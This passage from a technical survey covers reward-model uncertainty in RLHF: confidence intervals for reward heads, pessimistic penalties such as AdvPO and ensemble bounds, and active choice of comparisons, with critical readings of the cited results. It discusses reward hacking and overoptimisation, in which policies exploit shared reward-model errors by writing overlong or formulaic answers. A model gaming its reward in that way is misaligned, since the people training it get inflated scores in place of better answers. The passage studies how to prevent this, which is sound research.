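where s(x) is the rater's reliability. A rater with s(x) = 2 notices differences between answers more consistently than one with s(x) = 1, and a rater with a negative s(x) tends to choose the worse answer. The reward is linear in fixed features, and the reliability is linear in characteristics such as age and education. Because the two multiply each other, the loss can have several low points. Liu and colleagues therefore improve the reward weights and the reliability weights in alternating steps, and prove that this works if the starting values are close enough to the true ones.

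They also prove that the estimated reward is approximately normal when there are many comparisons, which gives the 95% interval

$$\hat\phi\cdot e \;\pm\; 1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{e^\top S\,e}{n}} .$$

If every rater had a known reliability of 1, the matrix S/n would be the inverse of H with Bradley–Terry weights and λ = 0, and the interval would be the same as the one from the Laplace approximation. Estimating the raters' reliability from the same comparisons adds uncertainty and generally widens the interval. The proof requires the comparisons to cover every direction of the embedding, which rules out any feature that has the same value for both answers in every pair. It also assumes that the number of features stays fixed as the number of comparisons grows.

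To check coverage, they simulated comparisons from a known reward with three features and a known reliability function with two unknown weights:

| Comparisons | Coverage of the weights | Coverage of four rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95.8% | 91.7 to 94.3% |
| 400 | 94.8% | 92.2 to 92.3% |
| 600 | 95.2% | 94.9 to 95.3% |

With 600 comparisons, coverage is almost exactly the intended 95%, and the intervals are a little over half as long as with 200. With 400 comparisons, coverage of the rewards is about 3 percentage points too low. That is more than chance would explain if this test used 2,000 simulated datasets, as the test of the weights did. The four rewards probably come from the same simulated datasets, so they are not four independent confirmations.

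This simulation tests the formula under ideal conditions. The features are fixed and few, the reward is exactly linear in them, and Liu and colleagues chose the four test cases without looking at the labels. The result confirms that the formula works when its assumptions hold, which is useful because the proven radius for a head with thousands of features is far too large to use. But the simulation does not include learned features, representation error or a policy that searches for overrated answers.

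Liu and colleagues then applied the method to a language model with 1.3 billion parameters and 2,048 features, using 42,306 comparisons from a diverse group of 1,500 raters. They took the features from the pretrained model, so the labels had not influenced them. They trained on 80% of the comparisons, which gave about 16 for each unknown weight, compared with 40 in the smallest simulation. They did not report coverage for this model, and they could not have measured it directly without a known true reward.

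Their interval for the difference between two answers also contains a mistake. They add the variances of the two rewards, on the grounds that the answers come from different language models and are therefore independent given the prompt. But both rewards use the same estimated head, so their errors are usually related. The correct variance is

$$\frac{e_0^\top S e_0 + e_1^\top S e_1 - 2\,e_0^\top S e_1}{n},$$

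and the interval leaves out the last term. When two embeddings have much in common, this term cancels most of the variance. In their two published examples, a film review and a cocktail recipe, the intervals extend 1.16 points to either side of the estimated difference. If the errors in the two rewards had a correlation of 0.9, the correct figure would be 0.37.

Intervals this wide produce many ties. Liu and colleagues compared two language models' answers to 805 prompts. They counted a win only if the interval for the difference in reward excluded zero, and they counted a tie as half a win. One model had a win rate of 50.373%, so it won only six more prompts than it lost. The two models may be equally good by this reward model's standard, or the intervals may be too wide to separate them.

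A less direct test is whether the lower bound helps to choose better answers. Liu and colleagues generated 128 answers to each of the 805 prompts and selected one either by its estimated reward or by the lower end of its interval. They then scored the selected answers with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model. For ordinary best-of-n sampling, the lower bound raised the average score by 0.7 to 2.2%, depending on how many answers they considered. It also helped in most cases when combined with three other adjustments to best-of-n sampling, for a total of 17 improvements in 20 comparisons. These comparisons reuse the same prompts and presumably many of the same answers, and Liu and colleagues give no standard errors, so the 17 improvements are weaker evidence than they appear.

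## Training a policy against the lower bound

Policies trained against a lower bound on the reward usually overoptimise less than policies trained on the plain score. Zhang and colleagues used the last-layer width to lower the reward of a policy as a whole, and judges preferred its answers to those of every other method in the study. It is less clear how much the width contributed, because the method also uses good example answers. Its lead over a control that used the same examples was within the margin of sampling error on each dataset.

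### A separate worst case for each answer

The simplest approach replaces each reward with the lower end of its interval:

$$r_{\text{low}}(x,y) = \hat\phi\cdot e(x,y) - b\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1}e(x,y)} .$$

The rest of the training stays the same. Most of the experiments below use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves the policy in many small steps.

This penalty can be more pessimistic than any single head in the ellipsoid would justify. For example, with the earlier matrix M = diag(100, 4), if the policy writes answers with embeddings (0,1) and (0,−1) equally often, each answer has a width of 0.5b, so the average penalty is 0.5b. But no single head gives both penalties, because the second weight would have to be 0.5b lower than estimated for (0,1) and 0.5b higher for (0,−1). Any value of that weight has opposite effects on the two answers, which cancel, so there is no uncertainty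 about the policy's average reward.

### One worst case for the whole policy

Adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO), the method of Zhang and colleagues, looks for a single head that is worst for the policy as a whole. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's answers minus the average embedding of a set of reference answers. The policy then maximises

$$\min_{\|\phi-\hat\phi\|_M\le b}\; g^\top\phi \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

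The Cauchy–Schwarz argument for a single answer also works here, with g in place of e. The worst head in the ellipsoid is φ̂ + u, where

$$u = -\,\frac{b\,M^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}} .$$

The worst-case improvement over the reference answers is therefore

$$g^\top\hat\phi - b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}.$$

In the example, if the reference answers have an average embedding of zero, g and the penalty are both zero. If the policy wrote (0,1) three quarters of the time, g would be (0, 0.5) and the penalty would be 0.25b. If it always wrote (0,1), the penalty would be 0.5b, the same as the per-answer penalty. As with Zhu and colleagues' bound, the joint penalty is never larger than the average of the per-answer penalties.

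The gradient of this objective is the same as if the worst-case head scored every answer, which gives each answer the reward

$$\hat\phi\cdot e(x,y) \;-\; b\,\frac{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}} .$$

An answer loses reward if it moves the policy further in the direction of g, and gains reward if it moves the policy back. When the policy writes (0,1) three quarters of the time, the worst-case head subtracts 0.5b from the reward for (0,1) and adds 0.5b to the reward for (0,−1), although the two answers are equally uncertain. This adjustment makes sense for someone who cares about the average reward, but a developer who needs every answer to be reliable may prefer the per-answer penalty.

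The joint penalty also has a practical weakness, because training has to estimate g from a sample of answers. Even when the true average is zero, the average of 64 unrelated answers will by chance have a width about one eighth that of a typical single answer. This estimate of g points in a random direction, so the penalty is mostly noise while the policy is still close to the reference answers.

Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic objective has the same form, but it uses the difference covariance H instead of M, keeps the reference embedding fixed, and has no KL penalty. Their guarantee requires b to be large enough that the ellipsoid contains the true head, and the values Zhang and colleagues use are almost certainly too small for that.

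### What the reference answers contribute

Subtracting the reference answers removes whatever they have in common with the policy's answers, including the arbitrary level of the reward, which can account for most of the apparent uncertainty. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten linear heads on one shared body and compared their scores on RewardBench. For reasoning problems, the average variance was 4.71 for the preferred answer's reward, but only 0.09 for the difference in reward between the preferred and rejected answers. For ordinary chat, the figures were 4.22 and 2.37. A per-answer penalty on the reasoning problems would therefore mostly penalize uncertainty that does not affect which answer is better.

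Using g does not fix the earlier problem with M, which can make the weight on a feature such as politeness look well known even if the comparisons never tested it.

Zhang and colleagues justify the reference answers differently. Multiplying out the penalty produces a term that pulls the policy's average embedding towards that of the reference answers, and they argue that this helps if those answers have a positive true reward on average. Nobody can check that condition, because comparisons do not determine which reward counts as zero. In practice, the quality of the reference answers is what matters. In the simulated runs, the reference for each prompt was the answer marked as preferred in the dataset. Answers from the fine-tuned starting policy would also work, but the policy would benefit less from being pulled towards them.

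AdvPO therefore receives information that ordinary PPO does not, and a fair test has to give the same answers to both.

### How b was chosen

The AdvPO paper chose b² from 1, 5, 10 and 15 by tracking the average confidence width of the policy's answers during each run and, every 100 steps, the average reward on validation prompts. The chosen value stopped the width from climbing late in training and gave the highest validation reward.

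In the runs with real human preferences, the only reward available for choosing a checkpoint was the reward model's own score, which overoptimisation inflates. For ordinary PPO, Zhang and colleagues selected the checkpoint with the highest validation reward alone. For AdvPO, they also required that the width not keep rising, which guards against this inflation to some extent. PPO might have done better under the same rule, so some of AdvPO's advantage may come from the choice of checkpoint.

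They also changed how the reward was scaled. Their PPO software normally divides rewards by a running standard deviation. This deviation kept growing, which steadily shrank the rewards, so they removed that step. They then rescaled AdvPO's penalised reward to match the original, using a ratio of running averages. The level of a reward is arbitrary, so this ratio is too, and it affects how strongly the reward counts against the KL penalty.

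### Simulated runs

The first test used the simulation described earlier, in which PPO without a KL penalty overoptimised on both datasets. With AdvPO, the gold reward stayed high, the policy stayed close to its starting point, and the average width stayed stable.

This shows that the penalty can prevent overoptimisation, but PPO was an easy baseline to beat because it had no penalty keeping the policy near its starting point. Almost any such penalty would have helped. In a similar simulation, Coste and colleagues stopped overoptimisation against a single reward model by raising the KL coefficient to 0.2, although this reduced performance considerably. A more demanding test would compare AdvPO with PPO at its best KL coefficient.

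### Judged comparisons

For the second test, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on the real human preferences and used a KL coefficient of 0.05. They had the policies respond to 200 HH prompts and 100 TL;DR posts, then compared the responses. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, because its verdict often depended on the order. If the two verdicts conflicted or GPT-4 declared a tie, three people voted.

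The alternatives were:

- plain PPO
- PPO with reference answers, which subtracts the reference answer's reward but has no uncertainty penalty
- a per-answer penalty based on the last-layer width
- a per-answer penalty based on three reward models with 3 billion parameters each
- a per-answer penalty based on five low-rank adapters
- AdvPO without reference answers

If a method wins a fraction w of n comparisons and loses a fraction l, the standard error of its lead is

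$$\sqrt{\frac{w+l-(w-l)^2}{n}} .$$

The table gives the percentage of wins, ties and losses for the first-named method, and its lead in percentage points with a 95% margin of error calculated from this formula.

| Comparison | HH: win / tie / loss | HH: lead | TL;DR: win / tie / loss | TL;DR: lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPO v. PPO | 31.0 / 49.0 / 20.0 | 11.0 ± 9.8 | 75 / 7 / 18 | 57 ± 15 |
| AdvPO v. PPO with references | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25.0 | 10.5 ± 10.7 | 55 / 6 / 39 | 16 ± 19 |
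| AdvPO v. per-answer width | 36.0 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 11.5 ± 10.7 | 67 / 3 / 30 | 37 ± 18 |
| AdvPO v. 3B ensemble | 43.0 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 12.5 ± 11.8 | 77 / 3 / 20 | 57 ± 16 |
| AdvPO v. adapter ensemble | 65.5 / 15.5 / 19.0 | 46.5 ± 11.0 | 84 / 0 / 16 | 68 ± 14 |
| AdvPO v. AdvPO without references | 36.5 / 33.0 / 30.5 | 6.0 ± 11.3 | 74 / 9 / 17 | 57 ± 15 |
| Per-answer width v. PPO | 33.5 / 39.5 / 27.0 | 6.5 ± 10.7 | 50 / 20 / 30 | 20 ± 17 |
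| Per-answer width v. 3B ensemble | 39.5 / 29.5 / 31.0 | 8.5 ± 11.6 | 64 / 8 / 26 | 38 ± 17 |

(The published lead over PPO with references on HH is 10.0, but the wins and losses give 10.5. The last TL;DR entry adds up to only 98%.)

On TL;DR, AdvPO leads plain PPO and both ensembles by far more than chance would explain. On HH, most of its leads are about 11 points with a margin of error almost as large, so the true advantage could be tiny or above 20 points.

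PPO with references is the most informative comparison because it comes closest to isolating the uncertainty penalty. AdvPO's lead over it could be zero on either dataset alone. Together, the datasets give AdvPO 126 wins and 89 losses. Two equally good policies would produce a gap at least that large only a little more than 1% of the time, which is fair evidence that this AdvPO policy was better than this PPO policy. But the calculation accounts only for the choice of prompts, not for variation between training runs, AdvPO's choice among four values of b², or its different rule for choosing a checkpoint.

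### Caution or imitation

Even a clear win over PPO with references would not prove that the width was responsible. In PPO, the policy cannot change the reference answer's reward, so subtracting it may make training steadier but does not change which policy is best. In AdvPO, the references also enter the penalty, which measures the distance between the policy's average embedding and theirs. A policy can lower the penalty by resembling answers that people preferred, and that could improve its answers even if the penalty had nothing to do with uncertainty. Replacing M⁻¹ with the identity matrix would test this, because the penalty would still pull the policy towards the reference answers but would contain no information about where the comparisons were scarce. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test.

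The references seem to matter a great deal on TL;DR. Without them, AdvPO's joint penalty did no better against the full method than plain PPO, which has no penalty. AdvPO without references lost 74 to 17, and PPO lost 75 to 18. The per-answer width penalty lost by only 67 to 30, so it may have done better than the joint penalty without references, even though the joint penalty is provably less pessimistic. On HH the order was reversed. The margins of error are too wide to rank the two penalties, and the published results do not compare them directly.

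The comparison with the ensembles also reflects differences in both uncertainty and reward model size. The three models with 3 billion parameters supplied both the rewards and the penalty, and were compared with a reward model more than twice as large as any of them.

### Penalties from ensembles

Coste and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that per-answer penalties can work. They used proxy reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, a policy with 1.4 billion and a gold reward model with 7 billion. To make the reward cautious, they used either the lowest score from five reward models or the mean score minus a multiple of the variance.

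Neither cautious reward led to overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers. The final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were correct, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of them were wrong. But the plain average of the five scores also gained up to 30% with correct labels, so much of the benefit in that case came from averaging, which makes the reward more accurate. A last-layer penalty cannot offer this benefit, since it uses a single reward model. With noisy labels, the plain average did lead to overoptimisation, so the penalty helped beyond what averaging achieved.

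Coste and colleagues found that the cautious rewards reduced overoptimisation in PPO but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 20 times larger. With noisy labels, the variance between the five reward models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their average, but only about 20% when it trained on the penalised reward. Most reasonable penalty strengths worked, and using five models instead of four made little difference.

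Later results are more mixed. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, compared PPO with two per-answer penalties, each based on three low-rank adapters, and scored the policies with a reward model of 13 billion parameters:

| Training reward | 2B: helpful | 2B: harmless | 7B: helpful | 7B: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
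| Plain PPO | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Lower confidence bound | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Both penalties did worse than plain PPO when the reward model used adapters on a 2-billion-parameter model, but with 7 billion parameters they did better in three cases out of four. A small reward model may have learned too little for its disagreement to be useful, which would fit the 3-billion-parameter ensemble's poor correlation on TL;DR earlier. However, on three instruction-following benchmarks, policies trained with the smaller reward model mostly did better with a penalty, so the result depends on the evaluator.

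### Dividing by the variance

Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty lowers an uncertain answer's score. Banerjee and colleagues instead make the policy respond less to uncertain scores, whether high or low. They define risk as the chance that training leaves the policy worse than at the start.

Suppose the measured rewards R(y) have independent normal errors with variances σ²(y), and training changes the probability of answer y by a small amount d(y). The variance of the measured gain is then the sum of σ²(y)d(y)². Charging the policy for this variance leads to changes proportional to

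$$S(y)=\frac{R(y)-c}{\sigma^2(y)},$$

where c is an average reward for the prompt that gives more weight to the more certain scores. Banerjee and colleagues prove that this direction has the lowest possible risk for small changes.

If two answers both have rewards 2 points above c, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, subtracting 0.1 times the variance leaves leads of 1.9 and 1.6, so training pushes the policy toward both almost equally. Dividing by the variance gives 2 and 0.5, which makes the push toward the less certain answer much weaker. If both rewards are 2 points below c, subtraction gives −2.1 and −2.4, so training pushes the policy hardest away from the less certain answer. Division gives −2 and −0.5, so the push away from that answer is the weaker one.

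For language models they use S as the reward in ordinary PPO. This no longer matches the theorem exactly, but versions that do match it are numerically unstable for long answers. The table shows how often the trained policy was worse than its starting point according to a gold reward model:

| Training reward | Pythia 1.4B, small change allowed | Pythia 1.4B, large change allowed | Qwen2.5 7B, small change allowed | Qwen2.5 7B, large change allowed |
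|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 15.5% | 37.8% | 27.7% | 64.3% |
| Minus 0.1 × variance | 15.7% | 37.2% | 26.7% | 62.3% |
| Divided by variance | 14.8% | 24.7% | 7.0% | 4.7% |

Subtracting the penalty made almost no difference here, possibly because the multiplier of 0.1 came from Coste and colleagues, whose rewards may have had a different scale. Doubling every reward quadruples its variance, so a good multiplier for one reward model can be far too small or too large for another.

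Dividing by the variance looks much better, but risk measures only whether a policy got worse. A policy that always improves by a tiny amount has no risk, so the table does not show which method produced the best answers. The reward model was also weak. Its 20 heads, on a body of 1 billion parameters, chose the preferred answer only 58.6% of the time on average after training on about 9,200 comparisons.

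The method needs a good estimate of the variance. In a synthetic test, the plain method made the policy worse in 3.4% of cases. Dividing by the exact variance reduced this to 0.8%. An estimate from five ensemble members reduced it to 2.3%, but an estimate from three members raised it to 5.2%. A last-layer width is computed from a formula, so it does not have this sampling noise. Banerjee and colleagues did not test one, and a width that is systematically wrong could be just as harmful.

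*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* applies a similar idea to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several answers to a prompt and standardises their rewards within the group. A single inflated score can distort the whole group. In the example that *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* gives, a wordy answer scores 20 and a good one scores 8. The group average is 9, so GRPO discourages the good answer and strongly encourages the wordy one. The proposed remedy multiplies each answer's standardised reward by

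$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}(y)},$$

where the noise variance comes from the width of an interval around the answer's predicted rating. If the real differences between answers have a variance of 4 and one answer's noise has a variance of 12, that answer keeps a quarter of its influence.

The width here means something different from the last-layer width. The reward model predicts a range of likely human ratings, which is then adjusted to contain, say, 90% of held-out ratings. The interval therefore includes disagreement between raters, which more data would not remove. Its guarantee applies to answers like those in the held-out set, but training moves the policy away from such answers. The conversion to a variance also appears to contain an error. It divides the full width of the interval by the normal quantile when it should divide half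 the width, which makes the noise variance four times too large.

The abstract claims that the method reduces reward hacking, but the published results cover only offline prediction. In all three datasets, the method's predictions were more accurate than those of the competing methods on the half of the test answers with the lowest uncertainty. The paper leaves broader tests in online policy training to future work, so the results are not yet evidence that the method prevents overoptimisation.

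### A penalty set by the KL coefficient

Hahami and colleagues try to remove the guesswork from the size of the penalty. They let an adversary replace the believed distribution of an answer's reward with a worse one, at a price of β for each unit of KL divergence between the two. The worst-case reward is

$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

If r is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation equals exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the formula becomes

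$$\tilde r = \mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

The formula also connects the ensemble rules. Its result approaches the mean score as β grows, because the adversary can change less, and approaches the lowest score in the ensemble as β approaches zero.

Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the KL coefficient of policy training, so β needs no separate tuning. They acknowledge that the two coefficients have different roles and say they equate them for simplicity. The resulting penalties are very large. With the KL coefficient of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used in PPO, the multiplier on the variance would be 50, whereas Coste and colleagues used 0.1. The multiplier would be 10 for AdvPO's judged runs and infinite for its simulated runs, which had no KL penalty.

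A large multiplier is risky when the distribution is not normal. Suppose eight of ten ensemble members score an answer 1 and the other two score it −1. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64. With β = 0.05, the normal formula gives −5.8, far below any member's score, whereas the exact formula gives −0.92.

A Bayesian last layer largely avoids this problem because its distribution over rewards is normal, or approximately normal for comparisons. Hahami and colleagues recommend it for this reason but warn that calibration then becomes essential. Their penalty is a multiple of the variance, so overestimating the standard deviation by a factor of two makes the penalty four times too large. Their paper is purely theoretical and does not test the penalty in training.

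They also treat each answer separately, which brings back the excess pessimism that AdvPO avoids. Applying their formula to the head's posterior N(φ̂, H⁻¹) and the policy's overall improvement would instead give

$$g^\top\hat\phi-\frac{g^\top H^{-1}g}{2\beta}.$$

This is a joint penalty like AdvPO's, but without b. It also shrinks smoothly as the policy approaches the reference answers, so noise in a small g has much less effect.

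### Errors that every model shares

An ensemble can catch an error only if its members disagree about it. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against ensembles of five reward models and found the ensembles more robust than single models, especially when each member came from a separate pretraining run. Even those ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all the members made similar errors and there was little disagreement to penalise. Policies rewarded for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and policies rewarded for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Assistants rewarded for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

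The last-layer width can detect one kind of shared error because it does not depend on disagreement between heads. Suppose five heads on the same frozen body train to convergence on the same comparisons with the same penalty on their weights. The loss has only one minimum, so the heads end up identical. They will give the same scores even to answers whose embeddings point in a direction that no comparison tested, but a width computed from H will be large there.

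In practice, heads trained together can still differ, probably because training stops before they converge. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that a reward model with three linear heads on a shared body reduced overoptimisation in PPO compared with a single head. The proxy reward model had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model 6.7 billion, and the results are averages over three random seeds.

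The width does not reflect errors that the reward model learned from the comparisons. Suppose people consistently preferred the longer answer in 10,000 comparisons, and the two answers in each differed by one unit along a length feature. With λ = 1, H is 10,001 in that direction. If the learned weight is 0.5, an answer 20 units longer than normal gains 10 points. With b = 3.9, the largest value used for AdvPO, the penalty is only about 0.8 points. The reward and the width both grow in proportion to length, so the lower bound keeps rising as answers get longer, even if people stop liking extra length after two units. The penalty would help only if very long answers also moved the embedding in some direction that was rare in training.

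A last-layer bound also cannot detect errors that come from pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues make this objection to methods that optimise against the worst reward in a calculated uncertainty set, naming both Zhu and colleagues' method and AdvPO. Such a set reflects the limited number of comparisons but is calculated with the pretrained features taken as given. As noted earlier, reward models from the same pretraining run tend to make similar errors. A single reward model comes from only one run, so its last layer cannot reveal them.

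Ensembles of adapters can vary some of the features as well as the head. *UMM-RM* cites a comparison in which adapter ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads, which suggests that uncertainty about the features matters. But in the AdvPO experiments, the adapter ensemble was the weakest of the methods compared with AdvPO on both datasets, even though Zhang and colleagues tried two versions and reported the better one. The adapters also share one pretrained model, so to find errors that come from pretraining, a developer needs a reward model with different pretraining or new human judgements of the policy's answers.

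## Using the bound to choose comparisons and explore

A wide interval is a reason for caution when the set of comparisons is fixed, but when people can label more answers, it shows which labels would improve the reward model most. Two studies that chose comparisons partly or wholly by interval width produced more accurate reward models than choosing at random, though they used small models and simulated annotators. Methods that explore during policy training often use a measure of novelty instead of the width, but novelty is not the same as uncertainty about the reward.

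### Subtract, add or seek out

Suppose a reward model gives these estimates for three answers, each measured against a reference answer:

| Answer | Estimate | Width | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| C | −3.0 | 1.5 | −4.5 | −1.5 |

With fixed data, a policy should prefer A, which has the highest lower end, because no later label will correct the mistake if B is overrated. If people judge the policy's answers as training proceeds, B is the better choice, because it may be the best of the three and new labels will correct its score if it is not. LinUCB chooses actions the same way. Someone only collecting labels for a reward model has no reason to avoid bad answers and might choose C, which has the widest interval.

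Adding the width therefore makes sense only if the answers it selects then get reliable labels. In most of the experiments below, another reward model supplies the labels, so exploration may also find answers that this second model overrates.

### One step of active labelling

A comparison gives information about a difference between rewards, so the developer computes √(ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ) for every candidate pair and has people label the pair with the largest value. The label adds ΔΔᵀ to H, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse directly:

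$$H_{\text{new}}^{-1} = H^{-1} - \frac{H^{-1}\Delta\Delta^\top H^{-1}}{1+\Delta^\top H^{-1}\Delta}.$$

If the pair's width was w, with b = 1, its new squared width is w²/(1 + w²). Starting from H = diag(100, 4), two labels change the widths as follows:

| Difference Δ | At the start | After labelling (1,1) | After also labelling (1,−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| (0,1) | 0.500 | 0.448 | 0.408 |
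| (1,1) | 0.510 | 0.454 | 0.420 |
| (1,−1) | 0.510 | 0.463 | 0.420 |

The last two pairs, (1,1) and (1,−1), start out tied for the widest. Labelling (1,1) leaves (1,−1) as the widest, so it is labelled next. Halving the width of a pair that starts at width w takes 3/w² repeated labels of that pair, which is 12 for (0,1) and 300 for (1,0).

Each label multiplies the determinant of H by 1 + w², so labelling the widest pair increases the determinant most. Statisticians call a set of comparisons that maximises this determinant D-optimal. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) lists recent work that combines D-optimal design with randomised exploration.

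These updates do not depend on which answer wins, so a developer can plan a whole batch before anyone labels it. With Bradley–Terry weights, each label adds σ′ΔΔᵀ instead, and σ′ depends on the predicted difference in score. For a pair with w = 0.5, one label cuts the width by 3% if the predicted scores are equal, but by only 0.2% if they differ by 4 points. Choosing the pair with the largest width ignores this effect and can waste labels on comparisons whose winner is already predictable. Multiplying w² by each pair's σ′ before ranking the pairs would correct for this.

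### Active Preference Optimization

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) applies this rule to prompts and answers together. Its algorithm labels the pair with the widest bound under the weighted H, refits the head and repeats. The final policy chooses answers using the average of all the fitted heads.

For any prompt, the final policy's loss is at most the radius times the width of the difference between the best answer and the chosen one, averaged over the rounds. The algorithm could have labelled that pair in any round, so the pair was never wider than the one it did label, and the widths of the labelled pairs must shrink on average. This gives a bound of order d/√(κT) after T labels, where κ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid. Earlier work had 1/κ in place of 1/√κ, and Bae and Lee made the same improvement for neural bandits.

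Das and colleagues also prove that choosing comparisons at random can fail. Their example has 10,000 prompts with two answers each. The better answer's embedding minus the worse one's is (1, 0) for every prompt except one, where it is (−0.5, 0.87). The true head points along (0.5, 0.87) and scores the better answer 9.2 points higher on every prompt. With 500 randomly chosen prompts, there is at least a 90% chance that the sample misses the exception and the better answer wins every comparison. The best-fitting head of the permitted length then points along (1, 0) and chooses the wrong answer for the exceptional prompt. Choosing by width covers both kinds of prompt within two labels, and if the better answer wins both comparisons, the fitted head is exactly right.

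But the proof measures the loss on the worst prompt. The average loss from random choice over all 10,000 prompts is less than 0.001 points, so the example matters mainly to a developer who worries about rare failures.

The practical version takes its features from a fine-tuned language model and omits the Bradley–Terry weights. It labels the pairs with the widest bounds in batches, without updating the matrix within a batch, so a batch can contain many nearly identical comparisons. Updating the matrix after each choice would avoid this and would not require any labels.

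In the first experiment, a sentiment classifier labelled pairs of film-review continuations, and GPT-2 supplied the features. A reward model trained on 5% of the 5,000 pairs, chosen by width, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. A policy trained with 10% of the labels beat one trained with the random 40% 60 to 40. The classifier always prefers the more positive text, so the labels were much less noisy than human ones.

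The second experiment used a model with 2 billion parameters and Anthropic's HH conversations. With 2,000 labels each, the policy based on chosen pairs again beat the one based on random pairs by 60 to 40. Das and colleagues had built the pool to put random selection at a disadvantage. In 56% of its pairs, the rewards differed by less than a point, compared with 43% in the source data. The result therefore shows a benefit in favourable conditions, and the same gain should not be expected from an ordinary dataset.

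### Buying a label only when in doubt

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, consider prompts that arrive one at a time. Their theoretical algorithm requests a label only if the pair's width exceeds a threshold. Each label multiplies the determinant of the matrix by at least one plus the squared threshold. Since embeddings have limited length, the determinant cannot keep growing that fast, so the number of labels stays bounded however many prompts arrive. This limit on labels is of order d² divided by the square of the smallest reward gap between a best answer and a worse one. It is loose for language models. With 4,096 features, a threshold of 0.1 and lengths limited to 1, the upper limit from their lemma is 22 million labels.

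Their language-model experiment uses a different rule. It trains a 7-billion-parameter policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model and treats β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] as the reward. The method requests a human label if the two predicted rewards differ by less than 1.5, and otherwise trains on its own prediction as if it were a human label. (The printed condition is reversed, but the text and the label counts fit this version.) A small predicted difference may mean only that people are evenly divided, so this rule does not measure epistemic uncertainty.

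| Training | Labels | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, partway through | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, complete | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Chosen labels and the model's own predictions | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| Chosen labels only | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |

Training on the chosen labels alone did no better than ordinary DPO with a similar number of labels, so the gain came from training on the model's own predictions. The gain also appeared only on one benchmark, TruthfulQA. On the other five, the method averaged 61.7, compared with 62.0 for complete DPO.

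### Choosing pairs with a Laplace approximation

Cercola and colleagues use last-layer uncertainty from the Laplace approximation. For each prompt, their method samples a head from the posterior and takes the answer that scores best under it. It then picks a rival that scores well, the rival whose predicted chance of winning has the highest variance, or one chosen by a mixture of the two criteria. This variance is small for lopsided pairs, where the sigmoid is nearly flat, so the variance criterion avoids the weakness of choosing by width alone.

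The reward model had 70 million parameters, and a larger reward model acted as the annotator. The baseline compared two random answers from the policy. The table gives accuracy on held-out comparisons:

| Choice of pair | 1,400 labels, three runs | 3,500 labels, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| Rival with the highest variance | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| Equal mixture | 59.7% | 61.6% |
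| Strong rival | 59.3% | 63.5% |

All the active methods beat random choice, but it is unclear whether the variance criterion was responsible. With 3,500 labels, the best method ignored variance when choosing the rival. Strong rivals may help because they are close in quality to the first answer, which keeps the comparison on the steep part of the sigmoid. Chen and colleagues make a similar argument for improving the opponent during training. Random choice did worse with more labels, which suggests that chance also affected these results considerably. Gleave and Irving found with ensembles that choosing by uncertainty does not always help.

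### Replacing the width with a count

In exploration during training, the policy itself generates the answers to compare. In *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add the width of the reward interval, computed at the policy's average embedding, to the policy's objective. They argue that if each prompt-answer pair has its own feature, the width becomes 1/√(N + λ), where N is the number of times the pair has appeared in the data. Their method, COPO, bases its exploration bonus on this count.

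Reducing the bonus to counts works for the individual covariance M, but their theory uses differences between embeddings, as in H. Suppose people compare answers A and B 100 times, and C and D 100 times, with λ = 1. Each answer's count gives a bonus of 0.10, and the difference between A and B has a width of 0.10b. But the difference between A and C has a width of 1.00b, because no comparison connects the two pairs and so the comparisons don't show whether A is better than C.

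Language models rarely produce the same answer twice, so COPO estimates the count with a small network. Each time an answer appears, the method assigns it a new random list of +1s and −1s, and the network learns to predict the list from a fixed language model's last hidden state for that answer. For an answer that has appeared m times, the best prediction is the average of its m lists. The mean squared value of that average is about 1/m, and its square root gives the bonus. The network also generalises between similar answers. Because the bonus depends on how often an answer or similar ones have appeared, it measures novelty rather than uncertainty about the reward.

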